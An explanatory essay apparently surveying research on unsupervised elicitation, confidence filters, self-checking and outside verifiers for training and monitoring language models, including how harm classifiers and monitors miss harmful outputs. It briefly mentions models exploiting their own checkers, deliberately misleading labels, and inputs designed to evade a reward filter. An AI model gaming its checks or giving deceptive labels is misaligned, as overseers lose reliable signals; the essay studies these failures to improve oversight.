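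Another test used statements by politicians and others, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all methods produced labels that mostly matched political leaning, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of one type of probe still matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. A similar test on news comments asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

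A coherence score could be higher for the wrong concept. Suppose a model can predict a held-out label with 80% probability when the other labels follow factual correctness, and with 90% probability when they follow political leaning. For 1,000 statements, the sum of log-probabilities is about −223 for correctness and −105 for politics, so the political labels score much higher. Consistency rules may not help, because a statement and its opposite rarely lean the same way politically, just as they can't both be true. If political leaning is unrelated to truth, about half the political labels are factually wrong, and all the errors come from the same rule.

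Errors in alignment data tend to be shared across examples because a model that labels thousands of replies for honesty applies much the same idea of honesty to each. Its mistakes then add up in training instead of cancelling out. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles, which may reduce this problem because an error caused by the wording of one principle affects only some of the labels. They found that mixing principles made the preference model more robust, but mixing them can't correct a bias in how the feedback model applies all of them.

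### Training data that are almost all safe

Developers often want a model to detect something rare, such as malicious code, but nearly all their unlabelled examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues reproduced this imbalance with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training data and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

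When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method except the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. It isn't trained on the command data, so the imbalance between safe and unsafe sequences can't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, while an unsupervised probe trained on balanced data reached 0.75.

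Even an AUROC of 0.87 is modest for a safety check. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC would have to flag about 38% of safe sequences to catch 90% of malicious ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, it would have to flag about 63% of safe sequences.

An unsupervised probe separates whatever varies most clearly in its training data. If every training sequence is safe, what varies most can't be whether a command is safe or malicious. Performance was already low with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to features such as length. But imbalance doesn't always hurt performance. On maths solutions, two types of unsupervised probe did clearly worse when all the training solutions were correct,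 but as well as or better than usual when all of them were wrong. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and it makes the effect of an unknown imbalance hard to predict.

### Questions with no answer key

Some questions have no answer that a developer could check a label against. For example, "How should the law treat the right to bear arms?" depends on values as well as facts. A good method should give claims about such questions an intermediate score, so that a confidence filter would leave them out.

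Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths solutions:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

$G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions, and $X$ is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the political claims. If both sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same average but the maths scores have four times the variance, the result is 80%, because the method separates the maths solutions more sharply.

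Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Most were therefore about as confident on political claims as on arithmetic. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. A confidence filter would have kept those labels along with the correct maths, so the data meant to teach truthfulness would also have taught a political preference.

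A method can also score low on this measure because it has learned to distinguish maths from politics, as some of the unsupervised methods had. This separates the two sets of scores without making either more accurate. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and made this shortcut easy. A real dataset might mix factual and contested claims about the same subject, which would make such a shortcut harder to find, but overconfidence could remain.

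### What easy labels and ensembles add

Labelled easy examples help most when the unlabelled data are misleading and the easy task uses the same concept as the hard one. The probe trained on number comparisons did well on malicious commands with the larger model, perhaps because that model represents "true" similarly across very different subjects. But the same approach labelled by political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. Number comparisons contain no political content, so they can't teach a probe to ignore it. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that training on easy data works poorly in practice when the shift to the hard data is large enough.

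Adding unsupervised training to training on the easy labels did not reliably combine the strengths of the two. On the mostly safe commands, the combined methods scored 0.75 or lower, while training on the easy labels alone reached 0.87 with the larger model.

Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least one of many directions in the model's internal state corresponds to truth. They tried two ways of weighting the probes. The first adds the probes in turn and reverses any that disagree with the running total on more than half of the examples. This favours whatever feature most of the probes share, which may be the misleading one. The second gives more weight to probes that do well on the labelled easy set, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that set counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

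Ensembles built from the main directions of variation were the only method that avoided the political shortcut, but they failed to avoid the toxicity shortcut in the news comments. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles and combinations sometimes help but no method reliably handles all three difficulties. A developer without labels for the new task would not know which outcome to expect.

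### Majority votes on whether to refuse

These tests mostly measured labels before any fine-tuning. The forum post *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* warned that training a model on its own feedback could strengthen its existing failures, although it noted that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm.

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used majority-vote rewards to train five small models on maths problems mixed with harmful requests. A separate safety model judged the replies. They conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour is more common at the start, refusals or harmful answers. Most models began by refusing most of the harmful requests and refused more often after training. In the three cases where a model began by mostly complying, harmful answers became more common in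 one, stayed about as common in another, and disappeared in the third.

The method took the last token of each reply as its "answer" in the vote, which helps explain these exceptions. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful replies end in many different ways. Suppose 40 of 64 replies are harmful and all end differently, while ten of the 24 refusals end alike. The refusal wins by ten votes to one, although most of the replies are harmful. Agreement therefore measures how uniformly replies end, and its effect on safety depends on which kind of reply has the more uniform endings.

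In all 15 combinations of model and harmful data, including those where the model became safer, training on the mixture left accuracy on the maths problems lower than training on maths alone did. Some models began to reuse the same openings or answers for many different problems. Mixing in ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests made all five models more likely to comply with harmful requests in a separate test.

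Khattar and colleagues also tried a filter that withheld reward unless the majority answer was a number, which would exclude most replies to harmful requests. It prevented the changes in one test but failed against inputs designed to get past it.

### Errors that several judges share

A confidence filter for harm labels can fail even when the scores are well calibrated. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. They accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 93% and otherwise sent the reply to a stronger model. They chose 93% because it was the lowest threshold at which the accepted verdicts were at least 95% accurate on a set of 100 labelled examples.

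On a larger set with human labels, Jev's expected calibration error was 0.014. Yet it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies (11.2%) as safe, and never confidently flagged a safe reply as harmful. Calibration error can be low because most verdicts are right, even when nearly all the serious mistakes are harmful replies passed as safe. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful replies but sent 63% of all replies to the stronger model.

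Other judges also missed many of these errors. Two open safety classifiers each missed about half of the same 30 replies, whereas each would have missed about three if their errors had been independent. In a later set, taken from the end of training, people judged ten of the confidently passed replies harmful, and two frontier models each caught only one of the ten.

Those ten cases were unclear. The two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. The shared errors may therefore be on replies that people also disagree about, so adding judges would not necessarily produce a right answer.

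### Biased human labels and silent failure

Human labels are also biased, which is the main argument for replacing them. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. ICM's labels beat individual human judgements on Alpaca. *One Bias After Another* reports that even the best reward models, which commonly learn from preference data, show sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and overconfidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such biases can pass from preference data to the reward and then to the model's behaviour.

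This is a good reason not to treat human labels as correct, but it doesn't show that model labels are safer. A pretrained model learned from human writing and can have the same biases. Many of the failures that Canavan and colleagues found were also on questions of fact, where the correct labels didn't depend on taste. One practical advantage of human labels is that a developer can see from disagreement between annotators that a question is unclear. Developers had no such signal from the bootstrapped labels on political claims.

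Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, but without those labels nobody can measure the methods' accuracy. Canavan and colleagues call this danger silent failure. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. It could do well on maths and standard preference data, then fail unnoticed in use until the consequences were serious. In Shafayat and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, fewer than 200 labelled problems were enough to show when accuracy began to fall.

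Ordinary safety benchmarks may not reveal the failure either. When Lee, Moon and colleagues trained a Llama model with Jev's verdicts rounded to safe or harmful, the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 28.7% to about 16%. But during the same training, Jev confidently passed a larger share of replies to harmful requests that a second judge labeled harmful. That share, measured over all replies to harmful requests, rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. When the reward was Jev's probability instead, it fell in all 11 runs. The true size of the increase is unknown because the second judge was unreliable. In an audit of two other runs, people agreed with only 13% of the misses it reported.

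Canavan and colleagues recommend testing unsupervised methods on datasets with the difficulties expected in real use, and caution that real tasks may have other difficulties. They did not test models that deliberately give misleading labels. Such a model could make its labels consistent with one another, and they would then get a high coherence score.

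## Comparison with checks from outside the model

Developers who can test outputs with an answer key or a program can select training data without using the model's confidence. The result of such a test doesn't depend on how confident the model is, so it still catches errors that a distribution shift has made the model confident in. He et al. attribute the performance of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 on maths, coding and science to reinforcement learning with checks of this kind.

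### What published training pipelines select by

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several kinds of check:

- A program. *K2-Think* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, all with outcomes that a program can verify. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also limits reinforcement learning to such prompts, to avoid training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".
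- The answer together with a record of the work. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a model for weather reporting, describes fine-tuning only on solutions that got full marks and had called the required tool at least once according to the server's log.
- A judge trained on test results. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's work passes its unit tests, which are short programs that check the code. The judge earns +1 when its verdict matches the tests and −1 when it doesn't.
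- Rules with a model as backup. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combines a rule-based maths checker with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which can recognise correct answers that the rules miss.

In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of the solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model passed, compared with 55.0% from a 27-billion-parameter model. The weaker model therefore supplied less training data. A confidence filter that keeps a fixed fraction would have kept the same share of each model's solutions.

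Programs that check answers also make mistakes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared five maths checkers on a small set of problems before training, with the results reviewed by hand. One checker dropped the exponent from $a^2$, another sometimes stalled, and two more had higher rates of both false acceptances and false rejections. If a checker misreads every answer with an exponent, its errors share a cause, so training on more problems will not average them out.

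The checker can itself be a model, in which case filtering may again depend on a model's confidence. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs, which usually have no final answer to compare with a key. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier was trained to predict the scores. A verifier can predict a low score correctly while inventing the flaw, so another model was trained to check whether the reported flaws were real. The verifier's score then served as the reward for training the proof-writing model.

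In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without any human scoring:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks that report several times and accepts it if most of the checks agree.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive this step, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a confirmed flaw, the proof gets full marks. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

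These labels depend on agreement among the model's own judgements. If each analysis has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it and the proof will get full marks. Shao, Luo and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no error rate. Mathematicians did grade the finished model's best proofs for recent competitions, and judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses.

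When the proof-writing model wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it at first tended to rate the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A worthless proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaws, and nothing if it gives the proof full marks. The model thus learned to express confidence in line with the verifier, which was first trained on human scores.

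Outsiders often cannot check how a developer selected the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that developers who release a research agent typically include the model and its training data, but not a reward specification that others can run. Outsiders therefore can't test whether the reward matched what the agent did.

### The same training with different rewards

Comparisons between published pipelines also reflect differences in models and data. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, kept the training procedure the same and changed only the reward. One version rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Another rewarded each solution by the log-probability that the original model gave it. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two maths tests:

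| Reward | MATH-500, stopped early | MATH-500, end of training | Minerva, stopped early | Minerva, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.8% | 66.9% | 26.6% | 27.2% |
| Original model's probability | 63.5% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
| Original model's probability, ignoring the end marker | 63.1% | 60.0% | 26.1% | 24.6% |

With early stopping, training with the confidence reward came within about three points of training with the answer key, but the model collapsed when training continued. The original model's probabilities stayed fixed throughout, so changing labels cannot explain this collapse, although they could explain the one in the majority-vote experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. Mittal and colleagues trace much of the collapse to a bias towards short solutions, which He and colleagues also saw with their probability reward. Most of the collapse disappeared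 when Mittal and colleagues left the marker that ends a solution out of the probability calculation.

The answer key helped most on difficult problems. On three sets of hard competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model did consistently better after training on correct answers than after training on probability. Without either kind of training, choosing the model's most probable solutions gave worse results than ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues tested only maths, but a shift towards problems a model finds harder would probably also increase the advantage of an outside check.

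### A model that checks its own arithmetic

A model can also check its answers with a procedure instead of reporting its confidence. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as $25+7\times3$. Such an expression may take many attempts to find but only a few steps of arithmetic to check.

Two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. In one version, the model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a separate prompt whether the solution was valid, and this verdict was the reward. Other versions used an exact scoring program or the entropy reward that had led to repetitive text in earlier experiments. Both models reached much higher accuracy with self-checking than with the entropy reward.

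The share of self-check rewards that matched the scoring program fell until about step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model exploiting its own checker. It then recovered and settled above 50%. The rate of truly correct solutions rose throughout, unlike in the runs with intrinsic rewards.

He et al. classify self-checking as an external reward because it relies on the puzzle being easier to check than to solve. It is better described as partly external. The rules of arithmetic are independent of the model, but the model has to apply them, and training can change how it does so, whereas a calculator would give the same result before and after training.

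The wording of the check mattered for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which learned successfully with only one of two checking prompts. The prompt that worked included instructions to reject empty or malformed expressions immediately and not to look for a new solution. An instruction-tuned version of the model succeeded with both prompts, improving from above 60% to over 80%. A shift to a new kind of task could likewise make a working self-check fail if the model follows the new instructions badly.

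A model may fail to check answers reliably even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models small sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Filtering by the model's own verdict raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model's answers from 8.8% to 25.8%, but changed the accuracy of the three smaller models by less than 0.1 percentage points. On maths problems, they also paired different models as solver and checker. A stronger checker produced a larger improvement, but the same checker produced a smaller improvement with a stronger solver, because the stronger solver's errors were harder to detect.

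### What an imperfect check does over many rounds

An outside check adds information that the model lacks, and it can help without being perfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model trained on another model's answers to arithmetic problems. Without a check, the new model was worse than the one that produced the answers, even with 50 times as much training data. A perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect check, the new model overtook the old one when the check scored about 0.6.

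That experiment covers a single round. Over many rounds, a biased check can pull the model towards its own errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression, where a model estimates unknown coefficients $\theta^*$. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example with inputs $x$ and output $y$ if

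$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\,\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

$r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. In each round, the model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and the model refits its coefficients to those that pass.

Filtering reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues prove that, if the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round, the model's estimate converges to $\theta_c$ instead of $\theta^*$. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate:

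| Round | Estimate, poor starting model | Error | Estimate, good starting model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.00 | 4.00 | 10.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 1.50 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 | 9.38 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 0.38 | 9.19 | 0.81 |
| After many rounds | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The poor model ends up better than it started, and the good one ends up worse. Both improve at first, so an early gain doesn't show how a model will end up. In the theory, a stricter verifier cannot remove the bias, because it only gets the model to the same final estimate faster.

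Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern when generating images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, then repeatedly trained it on the tenth of its output that a separate classifier rated most realistic. With a classifier that had seen 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an error score of 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000. Classifiers trained on fewer real images led to earlier plateaus or worse output. The method's success thus depended on the real data used to train the classifier.

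A language model has no single target like the true coefficients of a regression model, but the result still gives a reason to retest the verifier as training continues, particularly after a shift. A verifier that was nearly unbiased on the old data may be strongly biased on the new data, and its training scores would not show this.

### Collapse despite a code grader

Correct rewards don't guarantee stable training either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming, using a program to grade each solution as right or wrong. In one run, the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the tasks did not change. According to Lin, training first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model to brittle patterns that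 had earned rewards.

That was a single run, but the rise and fall recurred in repeated experiments with two sizes of model. Lin trained each model in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Runs | Average final accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method | not given | 11.8% | not given |
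| REINFORCE, resuming from the best point in each stage | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO, resuming from the best point in each stage | 3 | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% |

GRPO preserved more of the gains from one stage to the next, but within each stage accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak, as it did with REINFORCE. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two of three runs, but the third collapsed in its last stage. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the results don't establish which remedy is best.

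Training with an outside check doesn't always collapse. Mittal and colleagues trained a model on maths with an answer key, and training stayed stable for 500 steps. Their algorithm, data and tasks all differed from Lin's, so we can't tell which difference mattered. With a code grader, a developer can at least see the collapse because the reward falls along with accuracy, whereas a majority-vote reward may not fall.

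### Whether facts are easier to check than to recall

Self-checking works on puzzles because checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Checking may not be easier for factual questions, such as who won an election, because the model either remembers the answer or doesn't. Song and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. At every model size, filtering by the model's own verdict either raised accuracy by less than one point or lowered it.

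In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. They taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested recall and recognition during training. All the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, but reopened when the models trained on unrelated facts, because recall declined faster than recognition.

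Larger commercial models showed the same gap on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise precision from 50% to 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes. This may also explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no benefit. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training.

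They did test a form of concept shift by changing the answer to a fact the models had learned. After further training, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new one. The training texts contained the new fact but no statement that the old one was now false. A self-check would therefore fail to filter out an outdated answer in the training examples.

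Outside checks can also go out of date. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a reward can record exactly what an agent did and still favour an outdated fact if the agent searched an old copy of the web. After a concept shift, a developer has to update the answer key or source before using it as a check.

### Labelling a small sample

The cheapest outside check is often to label a small random sample of the kept data. If $n$ sampled answers have a true precision of $p$, the standard error of the measured precision is

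$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 labels and a precision of 80%, this is 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels:

| Labels | Standard error at 80% precision | Chance of missing an error found in 1% of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 78% |
| 100 | 4 points | 37% |
| 400 | 2 points | 2% |
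| 1,600 | 1 point | under 0.1% |

A sample of 100 would reveal a fall from 80% to 60% between two rounds of training. But a developer needs about 1,100 labels in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Even 100 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 3%, which may be too high if the errors are malicious commands that the filter passed as safe.

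Labelling some rejected answers shows whether the filter helps at all. In the confident-errors case from the second section, 42% of kept answers and 23% of rejected ones are correct. With 50 labels from each group, the expected difference is about twice its standard error, enough to suggest that more confident answers are still more often correct. If the rejected answers were more accurate than the kept ones, the developer would know that this relation had reversed.

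The sample must come from the new data and include answers the model is sure of. In the procedure by Shao, Luo and colleagues, experts may see the proofs on which the automatic checks disagree, but a proof goes straight into the training data if no analysis finds a flaw. Auditing only the disputed proofs would therefore miss errors that the verifier fails to detect. If the new data cover ten subjects equally, a random sample of 100 gives about ten labels per subject, with a standard error of 13 points for each subject. The developer may therefore need extra labels for the least familiar subjects, and may also need a new sample after each round of training.

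The labels also need to be accurate. If annotators misjudge 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a true precision of 80% appears as 74% on average. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error, so a small sample with careful labels can be more useful than a large one with careless labels.

Some data are too hard for annotators to label. He et al. note that reliable labels become harder and more expensive to obtain as models approach or surpass human expertise. Shao, Luo et al. found that scoring proofs took more time as the problems became harder and the errors subtler. In mathematics, a formal proof checker can replace the expert once someone has stated the theorem in a form the checker accepts. For programs with good tests, running the code can also replace the expert. Neither method helps with a normative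 question that has no agreed answer, or with a forecast whose outcome is years away.

For questions without known answers, a developer could audit the most similar questions that do have them. The developer would then have to assume that confidence works equally well on both kinds, which cannot be confirmed with unlabelled data.
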